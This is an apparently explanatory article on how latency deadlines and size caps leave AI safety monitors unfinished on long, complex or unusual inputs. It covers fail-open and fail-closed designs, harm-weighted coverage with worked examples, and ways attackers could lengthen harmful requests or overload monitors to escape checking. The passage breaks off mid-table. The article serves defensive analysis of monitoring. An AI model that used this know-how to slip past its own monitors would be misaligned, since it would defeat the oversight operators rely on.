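# Do the hardest inputs receive the least safety scrutiny under latency limits?

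## Safety checks that must finish in time

Companies that offer AI systems to the public usually run automatic safety checks, programs that check what a user sends, what the system replies or what it is about to do, and then allow or block it. Many of these checks must finish within a fraction of a second, and some process only a limited amount of text. Because some inputs take longer to judge, these limits could leave the inputs that most need checking unchecked.

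*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, which Uber runs in production, that checks both the customer's request and the assistant's reply. If a customer asks the assistant in a ride-booking app for a car to the airport, for example, a language model first reads the request together with a description of what the assistant is for, and either allows or blocks it. The assistant doesn't start until this check finishes. It may then look up prices or call other software before it writes a reply, and a second check reads the reply before the customer sees any of it. The customer therefore waits for the first check, the assistant's work and the second check in turn.

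On a single processor, at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, so two typical checks add about 40 to 50 milliseconds, excluding network delays. One check in ten took longer than about 60 milliseconds, and at the heaviest load one in a hundred took longer than 104 milliseconds.

A chatbot that shows its reply while still writing it must run the output check more than once. *Exstill* (2026), a chip maker's paper, reports that a model the size of a small safety checker took 27 milliseconds to write a short verdict on one Nvidia B300 processor, and 107 milliseconds to write the four verdicts that one long answer might require. These times exclude reading the text, and the company has a commercial interest in the delay because it is designing hardware to reduce it. Longer answers need more checks. Checking the text in larger pieces reduces the number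 of checks, but the user then waits longer for the first words.

### Deadlines and size caps

A *monitor* is any automatic check that judges the safety of an input, output or action. It can be a trained classifier, a language model, a fixed rule or a probe (a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity). Its *latency* is the time from sending it something to receiving its verdict, which varies widely by kind of monitor. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed several monitors on simulated robot tasks. Pure rules took almost no time per task, fine-tuned classifiers took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and designs that have language models reason or debate took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

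A *deadline* is the longest a system will wait for a check's verdict before it goes on without one or stops. Unlike a performance target, a deadline cuts off any call that overruns it. Uber's engineers want 90 percent of calls back within 100 milliseconds, but this is a target, so slower calls still return a verdict. Average latency doesn't show how many calls a deadline would cut off, because that depends on the slowest calls. One version of the prompt filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) had a median latency of 41 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 326, so a deadline of 300 milliseconds would leave at least one request in a hundred without a verdict.

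Operators often keep latency within bounds with a *size cap*, a fixed limit on how much text a monitor will read. Uber's cap is 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 2.1 percent of production prompts exceed it. Whether an input exceeds the cap depends only on the input. A deadline takes effect only after the monitor has started work, so the same input may meet it when traffic is light and miss it when traffic is heavy.

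Operators set these limits partly because people are waiting for a response. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports typical latencies of 200 to 600 milliseconds for safety models that write out their verdicts, and an input check of this kind must finish before the main model starts. Operators also set limits because requests share hardware, and a very long input takes up memory and processor time that other requests need. Pal and colleagues reject over-long prompts before any processing so that they don't slow other requests.

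For machines that move, the physical world sets the time limit. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives the example of a pedestrian who steps suddenly into the road, where a correct decision may still be unsafe if it comes too late. *Physical AI* (2026) observes that a robot's controller needs its next command at fixed intervals, while a learned model's computing time can vary. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the robots take a command every 50 milliseconds. The filter's fast mode, which substitutes a safe action when it detects danger, takes 43 milliseconds. A slower mode, which searches for a safe action closer to the original plan, takes more than four times the 50 milliseconds available. The experiments were unaffected only because the simulator waited for the filter.

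Some safety monitors meet their deadlines easily. The monitor in *VLA-Corrector* (2026) runs while the robot carries out its current action, usually finishes in under 28 of the available 100 milliseconds, and missed none of 500 deadlines. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) describes a roadside monitor as comfortably inside its 150-millisecond limit because 95 percent of checks took 118 milliseconds or less, but that figure doesn't show whether the slowest 5 percent met the limit.

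Software agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools step by step, are under a milder form of the same time pressure. One customer request can require a dozen or more steps, each of which must finish before the next begins, so checking every step adds a delay each time.

### When a check does not finish

If the deadline passes or the input is over the cap, the system still has to do something with the input. It has five options, which designers often combine.

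When a safety check does not finish in time, the system can *fail open*, meaning it lets the input or action through unchecked. Cloudflare's product documentation page *Usage considerations* describes a setting that lets a request proceed unevaluated if the checking service does not respond. The stated reason is to keep customers' applications working.

A safety check *fails closed* if it blocks any input it has no verdict on. For example, an online bank transfer fails closed if it lapses when the confirmation code never arrives. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter meant to keep AI coding tools from leaking confidential data, blocks a prompt if its classifier has not returned a verdict within ten seconds. Its designers reason that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

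A system need not make the same choice for every action. In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose failing closed for high-risk actions, such as irreversible operations or the use of privileged tools. They allow failing open for lower-risk actions if the system logs the case and passes it on for review. Their architecture has a working prototype, but they do not claim it is ready for production. Blocking does little harm when a chatbot declines to answer, but it can do harm in a car at speed, which cannot simply withhold its next action.

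*Truncation* means checking only part of an input and treating the verdict as if it covered the whole. Of the five responses, it is probably the hardest to detect afterwards, because the log may show an ordinary verdict without indicating that some of the text went unchecked. Splitting a long text into pieces and checking each one, by contrast, covers all of the text, but it takes more time, and a monitor that checks the pieces separately may miss a meaning that depends on two of them together.

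A system can also hand over the decision to a person or another monitor. Supermarket self-checkouts call an assistant when the weight on the scales doesn't match the scanned items. In a medical example from Malomgré and Simoens, a patient reports dizziness after starting a new drug and the AI drafts a reassuring reply. If the monitor's confidence in its judgement is too low, the system holds the draft back and queues the case for verification. Often another machine does the second check. In a *cascade*, a fast monitor checks every input and a slower one checks those on which the first had low confidence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement to image recognition work from 2001. A second check by a person or a machine also takes time, so the input must either wait or go ahead before the check is finished.

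The last option is to check after the system has responded or acted, which engineers call asynchronous monitoring. This adds no delay, but *Exstill* notes that the verdict may come after the user has read the text. An operator can still suspend an account or correct an answer at that point, though it may be unable to recover a payment or a deleted file.

### Coverage is separate from accuracy

*Coverage* is the share of inputs whose whole content a monitor finishes checking. The *detection rate* is the share of fully checked harmful inputs that the monitor flags. Accuracy on a test set where every check runs to the end reflects detection but not coverage. If a monitor finishes checking only 60 percent of harmful inputs and flags 95 percent of those, it flags 57 percent of all harmful inputs.

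*BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which three of Anthropic's Claude models screened biological sequences, some of them toxins and the rest harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to judge 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76 and 7 percent, respectively. A detection rate computed only over the sequences these two models judged would therefore rest on a small and unrepresentative share of the toxins. The true-positive rate changed by an order of magnitude depending on whether a refusal counted as a detection. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged every sequence, but the only one it flagged was harmless, so it detected no toxins. The refusals were due to policy rather than lack of time, but a deadline that kept the same toxins from being judged would distort the detection rate in the same way.

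The effect of low coverage depends on what the system does when a check doesn't finish in time. A system that fails open lets the unchecked inputs through, including harmful ones. If it fails closed, it blocks them, which hurts people whose legitimate requests are long or slow to judge.

### Long, complex and unusual inputs

*Difficulty* is how hard an input is to judge, measured before the live check and independently of it. The measure must be independent because, if "hard" meant that the check ran out of time, hard inputs would receive the least checking by definition.

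An input can be difficult to check because it is long, complex or unusual. A complex input requires the monitor to consider several parts together. For example, a reply can look harmless until it is read with the question it answers, which is why *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, judges outputs in the context of their conversation. An unusual input is unlike the examples the monitor was trained on. An input can be difficult in one way but not another. A ten-word message in a home-made cipher is hard to judge even though it is quick to read, whereas a forty-page document that opens with an explicit threat takes a long time to read but is easy to judge.

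In the test set that Pal and colleagues built for Uber's monitor, message length was a poor guide to difficulty. Overt attacks were the shortest messages, with a median of 14 words, and the easiest to catch. A generic language model with no list of permitted requests caught 93 percent of them. The same model caught only 57 percent of requests that were well-formed but outside the assistant's job, such as a travel request sent to a banking assistant. Those requests had a median of 23 words, and the monitor caught 94 percent of them when given a carefully revised list of permitted requests. No message exceeded 152 words, far below the 4,096-token cap, so the cap would not have affected the hard ones. However, the researchers generated most of the attacks from templates, so their brevity is weak evidence about what real attackers write.

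### The question in two parts

A deadline or a cap does disproportionate damage only if checks are less likely to finish on harder inputs and harm is concentrated in those inputs. If long inputs often go unread but are nearly all harmless business documents, little harm is missed. If harm is spread evenly over all traffic, the share of harm that goes unread equals the share of inputs that go unread.

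Overall coverage does not show what share of harmful requests goes unread. Uber's system does not fail open, but if one with the same cap did, the 2.1 percent of requests over the cap would go through unread and coverage would be 97.9 percent. About 2 percent of harmful requests would go through unread if harm were spread evenly, but half would if half of all harmful requests were over the cap, and coverage would still be 97.9 percent. An attacker would try to bring about the second situation by making harmful requests longer.

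The question arises in three settings. In content moderation, monitors screen what users send to an AI system and what it sends back, usually while someone waits. In reward scoring, a program grades a model's answers during training, and an answer that is too long or too slow to grade may receive a default score or be discarded, which affects what the model learns. In agent monitoring, the monitor judges a whole session of reasoning and tool use, which can grow far longer than any single message, and an action may take effect before the verdict arrives.

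## Why some inputs take longer to check

A monitor's latency has four parts. The input travels over a network to the machine that runs the monitor, and it may wait there in a queue until a processor is free. The monitor then reads the input (*prefill*) and writes its verdict (*decoding*). Some monitors write a single word, while others write their reasoning first.

Network time depends mainly on where the monitor runs and hardly at all on the length of a text message, but it can use up much of a tight deadline. Pal and colleagues found that models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently answer within Uber's 100-millisecond deadline. Queueing time depends on how much other work has arrived. Reading time grows with the length of the input, and writing time grows with the number of tokens the monitor writes, which may be larger for complex inputs.

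### Reading and writing

Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving*, put the processing time of a request into one formula, which leaves out the network and the queue:

S = s₀ + αP + βD

Here P is the number of tokens the model reads and D the number it writes. The time per token is α for reading and β for writing, and s₀ is a fixed overhead. Writing a token takes far longer than reading one. A model can read many tokens at once because the whole text is already there, but it has to write them one at a time because each depends on those before it.

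Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a monitor needs a fixed 30 milliseconds per input, which includes giving its one-word verdict, and reads 20 tokens per millisecond. An input of 1,000 tokens takes 30 + 50 = 80 milliseconds, and one of 4,000 tokens takes 30 + 200 = 230. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, the monitor can't finish checking the longer input, whatever it contains. The longest input it can finish in time is 1,400 tokens.

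Checking time in real monitors doesn't exactly follow this straight line. Many servers process text in fixed-size chunks, so the time rises in steps. Most language models also compare each token with every earlier one, which makes very long texts disproportionately slow to check.

A monitor usually receives the same instructions before every input, and these can be much longer than the input. With *prefix caching*, the server saves the results of reading those instructions and reuses them for every request that begins with the same text, so it only has to read the new text. If the 4,000 tokens in the illustration consist of 3,000 tokens of instructions and a 1,000-token message, caching the instructions shortens the check from 230 milliseconds to about 80. In Uber's system, the shared text makes up about 93 percent of the tokens the monitor receives.

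Caching doesn't help with a long message the server has never seen, and it makes message length matter more in relative terms. In the illustration, a 100-token message would take 185 milliseconds without the cache, and the 1,000-token message would take only a quarter longer. With the cache, the times are 35 and 80 milliseconds, so the long message takes more than twice as long.

A monitor can use the same principle to follow a reply while the main model is writing it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a monitor that reads its policy and the user's request once, then processes the reply token by token. Each step took 22 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100 processor, and 24 milliseconds when the monitor followed 64 replies at once. Because the monitor scores one token while the main model produces the next, it delays the reply only if its step takes longer than the main model's.

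### One-word verdicts and written reasoning

A monitor that writes a single token does the same amount of computation on a riddle as on a plain threat of the same length. Na (2026) calls this computation "constant in the difficulty of the case" in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*. Na's monitor, ResponseGuard, writes no tokens. It processes the request, the reply and any image in one pass and returns a probability of harm, which took 68 milliseconds. A monitor that wrote about 238 tokens per verdict, most of them reasoning, took about 10 seconds on the same kind of processor. ResponseGuard still takes longer when it has more input to process, and an image added 88 milliseconds.

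In *RealGuard* (2026), monitors also took longer the more text they wrote. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, wrote about 3 tokens and took 29 milliseconds. Roblox Guard 1.0 wrote 54 tokens and took 244 milliseconds, and GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, took 792 milliseconds. These times are comparable only within one paper because hardware and software differ between papers. Another team timed Llama Guard 3 at 111 milliseconds, almost four times as long.

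If the monitor in the illustration takes 10 milliseconds to write a token, it could read 200 tokens in the same time. Suppose it writes 50 tokens of reasoning about a plain 1,000-token message and 200 about a puzzling one of the same length. Checking the plain message then takes about 0.6 seconds, and checking the puzzling one takes about 2.1. A message would have to be 30,000 tokens longer to add the same 1.5 seconds through reading time alone.

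A monitor that reasons before giving its verdict may run out of time and have nothing to report. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found a similar problem when running Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens. The model spent all its tokens on reasoning and wrote no answers, and its accuracy was 8.4 percent. *Protect* (2025) avoids this problem by having the model write the verdict first, after a median of 65 milliseconds for text, and the explanation afterwards, so the explanation cannot improve the verdict.

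Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, tried to keep the benefit of reasoning without having the monitor write it out. They first trained their monitor, CoLaGuard, to write its reasoning, then replaced the written steps one by one with *latent* steps, in which the model feeds its internal state back into itself and produces no text. The finished monitor takes six latent steps on every input and then writes its verdict.

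To find out whether the latent steps matter, the researchers reduced the number of latent steps in the finished 8-billion-parameter monitor to four, two or none. They scored each version by macro-F1 on ten moderation tests. F1 combines the share of harmful items a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and macro-F1 gives every test equal weight.

| Monitor | Time per check (ms) | Macro-F1 |
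|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 111 | 75.55 |
| CoLaGuard, no latent steps | 236 | 80.92 |
| CoLaGuard, 2 steps | 256 | 82.31 |
| CoLaGuard, 4 steps | 294 | 82.43 |
| CoLaGuard, 6 steps | 342 | 83.78 |
| GuardReasoner (written reasoning) | 4,408 | 83.77 |

Six steps added 106 milliseconds and raised the score by 2.86 points, with almost no gain between two and four steps. Giving this monitor less time would make its verdicts worse even if every check finished. The experiment doesn't show whether hard inputs benefited most, because the researchers did not split the scores by difficulty. It also doesn't link latency to complexity, since every input receives the same number of steps.

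Part of the loss at zero steps may also come from removing something the monitor had learned to rely on. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, avoided this problem by training the same small Llama model twice on the same data, once to write reasoning before its verdict and once to give only the verdict. The two versions scored almost the same, 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Na suggests that either moderation doesn't need written reasoning or current tests are too easy for it to improve scores.

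Which of these explanations is right affects how much complexity can slow a check. If reasoning adds nothing, operators can use single-pass monitors, and complexity will not affect latency. But in the ResponseGuard experiments on text, the reasoning monitor had its clearest advantages on requests with ambiguous intent. If that holds more widely, hard inputs are the ones for which reasoning is worth the extra time.

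### Waiting behind other requests

The same input can take 40 milliseconds to check one time and 300 another. Engineers call the latency of the slowest few percent of calls *tail latency*. In *Reflex-Guard*, it was about eight times the median. These calls are slow partly because programs on a shared machine compete for its processor and memory, and partly because requests wait in a queue.

If a check is slow because the machine is busy, the operator can send a copy of the request to another machine and use whichever verdict arrives first. This doesn't help with a long input, which takes a long time to check on any machine.

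Even when slow checks are rare, an input that needs many checks is more likely to hit one. Suppose a monitor checks a long answer in 20 pieces and each check has an independent 1 percent chance of being slow. The chance that at least one is slow is 18 percent, and with 100 pieces it is 63 percent.

Zhang and colleagues use a standard approximation for the average wait in a queue that serves requests in order of arrival:

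W ≈ (Cₐ² + Cₛ²)/2 × p/(nμ − λ)

The denominator of the right-hand fraction is the number of requests the system can finish per second (nμ) minus the number that arrive per second (λ). As traffic approaches capacity, this difference shrinks and the wait rises steeply. The chance that a request has to wait is p. Cₐ² and Cₛ² measure how irregular the arrivals and the processing times are. With random arrivals, Cₐ² is 1. If every check takes equally long, Cₛ² is 0 and the left-hand fraction is one half. If a few very long checks raise Cₛ² to 3, the fraction is 2, so the average wait is four times as long at the same load.

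Every request in such a queue waits, including short and easy ones, so the queue alone does not make harder inputs take longer. Long inputs have less time to spare before the deadline. In the illustration, a 25-millisecond wait pushes the 1,000-token message from 80 to 105 milliseconds, past the deadline, while a 200-token message goes from 40 to 65 milliseconds and still finishes in time.

Modern servers reduce this blocking with *continuous batching*. A server processes many requests together and adds new ones as others finish, so a short request does not have to wait for a long one to end.

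Some schedulers give short requests priority, which lowers the average wait but makes long requests wait longer. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, the average wait of a long request is 1/(1 − ρ) times that of a short one, where ρ is the share of capacity in use. Long requests wait on average twice as long as short ones at half load and ten times as long at 90 percent. If short requests keep arriving fast enough, a long one may never be processed.

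To prevent starvation, the scheduler in *Clairvoyant* (2026) moves a request to the front once it has waited three times as long as a short request takes to process. In that system the limit is about six seconds, which is reasonable for a chatbot but too long for a monitor that must respond within a fraction of a second. Starvation is not inevitable, though. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) tested another scheduler at 99 percent load, with nine short requests for every long one, and the latency of long requests did not grow during the test.

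Researchers designed these schedulers for general language-model services. Zhang and colleagues' scheduler sorts requests by predicted response length, which is the same for every input if the monitor writes only one token. The priority rule is therefore a greater concern for monitors that reason or share a server with a chatbot.

### How closely latency follows difficulty

Checking time is closely linked to input length, because a monitor that covers the whole text has to read all of it. *Protect* gives indirect evidence of this. In its comparison of several models, latency differed mainly because the models' instruction templates turned the same user query into inputs of different lengths.

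Prompt length has less effect on checking time when the monitor works alongside the main model. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that evaluates each token of a reply as it appears. The monitor added about 2.3 milliseconds per reply token, even as the user's prompt grew from 128 to 2,048 tokens. The total added time still grew with the reply, from about 1.2 seconds for 512 tokens to 2.4 seconds for 1,024, spread over the time the main model took to write it.

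Whether more complex inputs take longer to check depends on the monitor. Complexity makes practically no difference if the monitor writes one token or takes a fixed number of latent steps. For monitors that reason at whatever length they need, the most relevant evidence comes from *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025). Davidson asked 1,854 people and six reasoning models to make content moderation decisions by choosing which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The difficulty was set in advance, with a pair being easy if one post contained a much more offensive slur than the other and hard if both contained the same slur. All the inputs were similar in length, so length could not explain the results.

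People took 31 percent longer when both posts contained the same slur, and the models wrote 51 to 306 percent more reasoning. When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the models' reasoning length correlated strongly with people's decision times (0.85 to 0.93). For single pairs, the correlations were only 0.15 to 0.19, partly because individual decision times vary for many other reasons. An operator could predict fairly well which kinds of case will take longest, but not which individual messages. The study tested general-purpose models choosing between two posts, so a dedicated monitor that allows or blocks one message might behave differently.

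Tests of reasoning outside moderation mostly also find that models write more on harder problems. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, the number of tokens rose roughly exponentially with difficulty. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports averages of 4,000 to 11,000 tokens on trivial puzzles and 20,000 to 61,000 on the hardest. Turning down a model's reasoning effort doesn't necessarily remove the difference. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, even at the lowest of three effort settings, wrote more about sums that involve carrying a digit than about sums that don't.

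Models can write less when a problem is extremely complex. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that three reasoning models wrote more as puzzles became more complex, but less once the complexity passed a threshold. Newer models sometimes do the same. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 102,000 tokens on its failed attempts at the easiest level and 74,000 at the hardest. However, *OckBench* (2025) found that token use on rarely solved problems varied widely and was often large. If monitors also write less on the most complex inputs, they will finish checking some of them within the deadline, but their verdicts will be poorly reasoned.

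Na's results are another reason for caution, because the length of the tested monitor's reasoning was almost unrelated to whether its verdict was correct (correlation −0.03). If hard cases drew both longer reasoning and more errors, longer reasoning should go with more errors. The extra reasoning may have prevented just enough errors to hide this pattern, but resampling the reasoning changed only 2.5 percent of the verdicts on text, so the reasoning probably had little influence either way.

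The link is weakest for unusual inputs, and the best evidence for this concerns languages. Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* that the same content often takes far more tokens in a less common language. Every monitor takes longer to read more tokens. If a language needs three times as many tokens as English, a message that takes 80 milliseconds in the illustration would take 180.

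Models can also write more slowly in less common languages. Many services speed up writing with *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This saves time only when the large model accepts most of the draft, and small models draft poorly in languages that were rare in their training data. In tests by Paudel and colleagues, one pair of models gained almost no speed in most of the nine less common languages, but sped up well when translating into common ones. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports a gap of up to 65 percent in speed-up between English and Japanese. This would slow a monitor only if it wrote its reasoning in the affected language, so a monitor that writes a single token would be unaffected.

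Other kinds of unusual input can be quick to check. A single-token monitor would rarely miss a deadline on a short message in cipher, although its verdict might well be wrong.

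## How a deadline leads to uneven checking

When hard inputs take longer to check, a deadline cuts off a larger share of their checks. To see how much harm this leaves unchecked, an operator needs to measure *harm-weighted coverage*, the share of harmful inputs that receive a completed check.

### The formula

Let x be a kind of input, such as a document of more than 4,000 tokens. Let c(x) be the probability that the monitor finishes checking an input of that kind in time, and h(x) the probability that such an input is harmful. E is the average over all inputs the system receives, so E[c] is ordinary coverage and E[h] is the share of inputs that are harmful.

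Suppose that within each kind of input, the monitor finishes harmful and harmless ones equally often. Then E[c·h] is the share of all inputs that are both harmful and fully checked. Dividing it by the share that are harmful gives the quantity of interest:

harm-weighted coverage = E[c·h] / E[h]

The covariance of c and h, written Cov(c,h), equals E[c·h] − E[c]·E[h]. It is negative if the monitor is less likely to finish the kinds of input that are more often harmful. Substituting it into the formula gives

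E[c·h] / E[h] = E[c] + Cov(c,h) / E[h]

The first term on the right is ordinary coverage. The second corrects for which inputs have unfinished checks. It is zero if completion is unrelated to harm, and negative if checks are left unfinished more often where harm is common. Average coverage can be high despite a large gap only when this second term is negative.

The correction can be large because harm is usually rare, which makes the divisor E[h] small. If 1.5 percent of checks don't finish and 0.2 percent of inputs are harmful, the unfinished checks could include all of the harmful inputs or none of them. Harm-weighted coverage could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, even though overall coverage is 98.5 percent.

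Statisticians use the same algebra for surveys. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that when an average is computed only from recorded values, its error equals the covariance between a value and whether it was recorded, divided by the share of values recorded. This identity is exact and holds however the data were collected. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump in 2016 and reporting it in a survey. Even with a correlation this weak, answers from 2.3 million voters would estimate Trump's vote share no more accurately than a random sample of about 400.

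### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a system receives one million requests, of which 90 percent are easy to judge, 8 percent are medium and 2 percent are hard. Harmful requests make up 0.1 percent of the easy group, 0.5 percent of the medium group and 5 percent of the hard group. The monitor finishes 99.9 percent of its checks on easy requests, 97 percent on medium ones and 40 percent on hard ones. Among harmful requests whose checks finish, it flags 95 percent of the easy ones, 90 percent of the medium ones and 70 percent of the hard ones.

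| Band | Requests | Checks finished | Harmful requests | Harmful, check finished | Harmful, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900,000 | 899,100 | 900 | 899 | 854 |
| Medium | 80,000 | 77,600 | 400 | 388 | 349 |
| Hard | 20,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 280 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 984,700 | 2,300 | 1,687 | 1,483 |

The monitor finished checking 98.5 percent of all requests but only 1,687 of the 2,300 harmful ones, so harm-weighted coverage is 73.4 percent. It flagged 1,483 of those 1,687, a detection rate of 87.9 percent on finished checks. The *catch rate*, the share of all harmful requests that the monitor flags, is 73.4 percent times 87.9 percent, or 64.5 percent. An operator who knew only the overall coverage and the detection rate might multiply them and expect to catch about 87 percent of harmful requests.

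The formula gives the same result. The covariance is only −0.00058, but dividing it by the overall harm rate of 0.0023 gives a correction of −25.1 percentage points. The share of requests that get a finished check is therefore 98.5 percent overall but 73.4 percent among harmful requests. The 1.5 percent of requests without a finished check include 27 percent of the harmful ones.

Harmful requests are also underrepresented in the finished checks, at 1.7 per thousand compared with a true rate of 2.3. Even if experts reviewed every finished check and corrected every mistake, they would underestimate the harm rate by about a quarter.

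Medical researchers call a related error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives an invented example in which 500 patients have a cancer scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, or 91 percent. If the patients who had a biopsy are typical of their groups, the full 500 include about 67 cases with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, so the scan detects only about 57 percent of cases.

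A rate computed only from complete records is misleading if the incomplete ones differ, whether they lack a biopsy, as in medicine, or the monitor's verdict, as in monitoring. In the three-band example, the monitor would detect 83.3 percent of harmful requests if it finished every check. The rate on finished checks is higher, at 87.9 percent, because few of them involve hard requests.

Finishing every check would therefore catch 432 more harmful requests, raising the catch rate from 64.5 to 83.3 percent. The increase is smaller than the 613 harmful requests with unfinished checks because the monitor would still miss some of them.

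The invented detection rate of 70 percent may be too high for very long inputs. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful texts among harmless Wikipedia passages and tested 15 versions of existing monitors. On average, the monitors flagged 76 percent of the harmful inputs at about 250 words and 25 percent at about 32,000 words. When they filled the space with copies of the harmful text instead, the rate fell only from 85 to 68 percent. The main problem was therefore that harmful text made up too little of the input.

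If the monitor detected 25 percent of harmful requests in the hard band, finishing the 600 missing checks on those requests would catch 150 of them, compared with 420 at a 70 percent detection rate. Giving a monitor more time on long inputs helps little if it can't classify them accurately even when it finishes.

### The effect needs both links

If the same 2,300 harmful requests were spread evenly over the million requests, with everything else unchanged, the hard band would contain only 46 of them. Harm-weighted coverage would rise to 98.5 percent, the same as ordinary coverage, and the catch rate would rise to about 93 percent, even though the monitor would still leave 60 percent of hard requests unchecked.

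If the harm is back in its original bands and the monitor finishes 98.5 percent of checks in each band, the catch rate is 82 percent. It stays below 93 percent because the monitor is worse at judging hard requests, which now contain much of the harm. So of the 28.5-point gap between 64.5 and 93 percent, about 17.5 points come from the uneven completion of checks and 11 from the monitor's weaker judgment on hard requests.

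Longer sessions can also be less likely to be checked in full, even when every action is equally likely to be checked. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) points out that if a monitor covers 99 percent of actions, the chance that at least one of n independent actions escapes it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. On that assumption, the monitor fully checks 90 percent of sessions with 10 actions, 61 percent of those with 50 and 13 percent of those with 200. A single harmful action still has a 99 percent chance of being checked, however long the session is. Missed checks matter more when the monitor must see several actions together to recognise the harm.

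### When harmful inputs are short and ordinary

The second link, between difficulty and harm, can be absent or even reversed. Suppose 2,200 of the 2,300 harmful requests are easy, 90 are medium and 10 are hard. Harm-weighted coverage is then 99.5 percent, higher than ordinary coverage, and the catch rate is about 94 percent. The 12,000 hard requests with unfinished checks include only 6 harmful ones, so extending those checks would catch at most 6 more harmful requests.

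Evidence from the software site GitHub shows that the link between length and harm can be weak. An earlier study of about 900 GitHub discussions found that toxic ones were much longer, with a median of 11 comments against 6 for the others. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) compared 946 toxic conversations with 123,811 others and found medians of 4 and 3. The difference was larger among longer conversations, where the top quarter of toxic ones had at least 8 comments and the top quarter of the others had at least 5. A cap that affected only the longest conversations would still affect a larger share of the toxic ones, but most toxic conversations would be too short to reach it.

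Uber's test set contains examples of both patterns. The overt attacks were slightly shorter than legitimate messages, which had a median of 17 words. The longest messages, with a median of 37 words, combined a legitimate request with an attack or an off-topic request. But Pal and colleagues used a program to join the two parts, so their method produced the extra length.

Test sets can accidentally create a link between length and harm. In the robot tests reported in *RESCUE* (2026), all 262 failures ran until a limit of 220 steps, and the length of each attempt perfectly separated failures from successes. An operator who relied on such a result alone would conclude that long sessions are dangerous, when the failures were long only because of how the tests ended.

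Ordinary-looking requests can also lead to harmful replies. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, sent 1,250 prompts written by trained annotators to two OpenAI models with content filtering turned off. Of the 141 harmful replies, 32 followed prompts the annotators rated safe, though 29 of those 32 were in the lowest category of harm. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover set categories, so these figures don't show how often safe-looking prompts lead to harmful replies in live traffic.

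In some systems the harmful inputs are the quickest to check. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter for a language model that helps security analysts investigate alerts. The filter first checks each log entry for hidden instructions. If the entry passes, the model analyses it and the filter then checks the analysis. Blocked entries took about half a second because the process stopped after the first check, while entries that passed took 10 to 15 seconds.

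The first check blocked 189 of 200 attacks and one of 1,000 harmless entries. A five-second deadline on the whole process would thus cut off nearly all the harmless entries and only about 11 attacks. Overall coverage would be about 16 percent and harm-weighted coverage about 95 percent. But the first check missed those 11 attacks, so the deadline would also remove the last chance to catch them.

### Creating the link on purpose

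Even if most harmful inputs today are short and ordinary, people who learn where checking stops can change their inputs to fall beyond that point. In the three-band example, suppose the senders of 500 harmful easy requests rewrite them to fall in the hard band. The catch rate drops from 64.5 to about 50 percent, but overall coverage falls by only 0.03 percentage points, so an operator watching coverage would be unlikely to notice.

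An attacker can also use up the resources a protection depends on. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, describes failing open as a design flaw. Its example is a network switch, a device that normally sends each message only to its recipient. If an attacker overfills its address table, the switch may start sending messages to every connected device, including an eavesdropper's. MITRE attributes such designs to a wish to keep products working and support costs low, and warns that they give administrators a false sense of security. A safety monitor that fails open has a similar weakness, because heavy traffic can make it miss deadlines even on easy inputs.

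If a system fails closed, meaning it refuses any request the monitor hasn't finished checking by the deadline, an attacker gains nothing by delaying the check on a harmful request. But someone can then overload the monitor to make the system refuse other people's legitimate requests.

### What each response does to hard requests

In the original three-band example, 12,000 hard requests don't get a finished check, of which 600 are harmful and 11,400 are legitimate. The table shows what happens to them under each of the five responses, excluding false alarms. The truncation row assumes that the monitor reads the harmful part in half of the harmful requests and flags 70 percent of those.

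| Response | The 600 harmful requests | The 11,400 legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | All go through | All go through |
| Fail closed | None go through | None go through |
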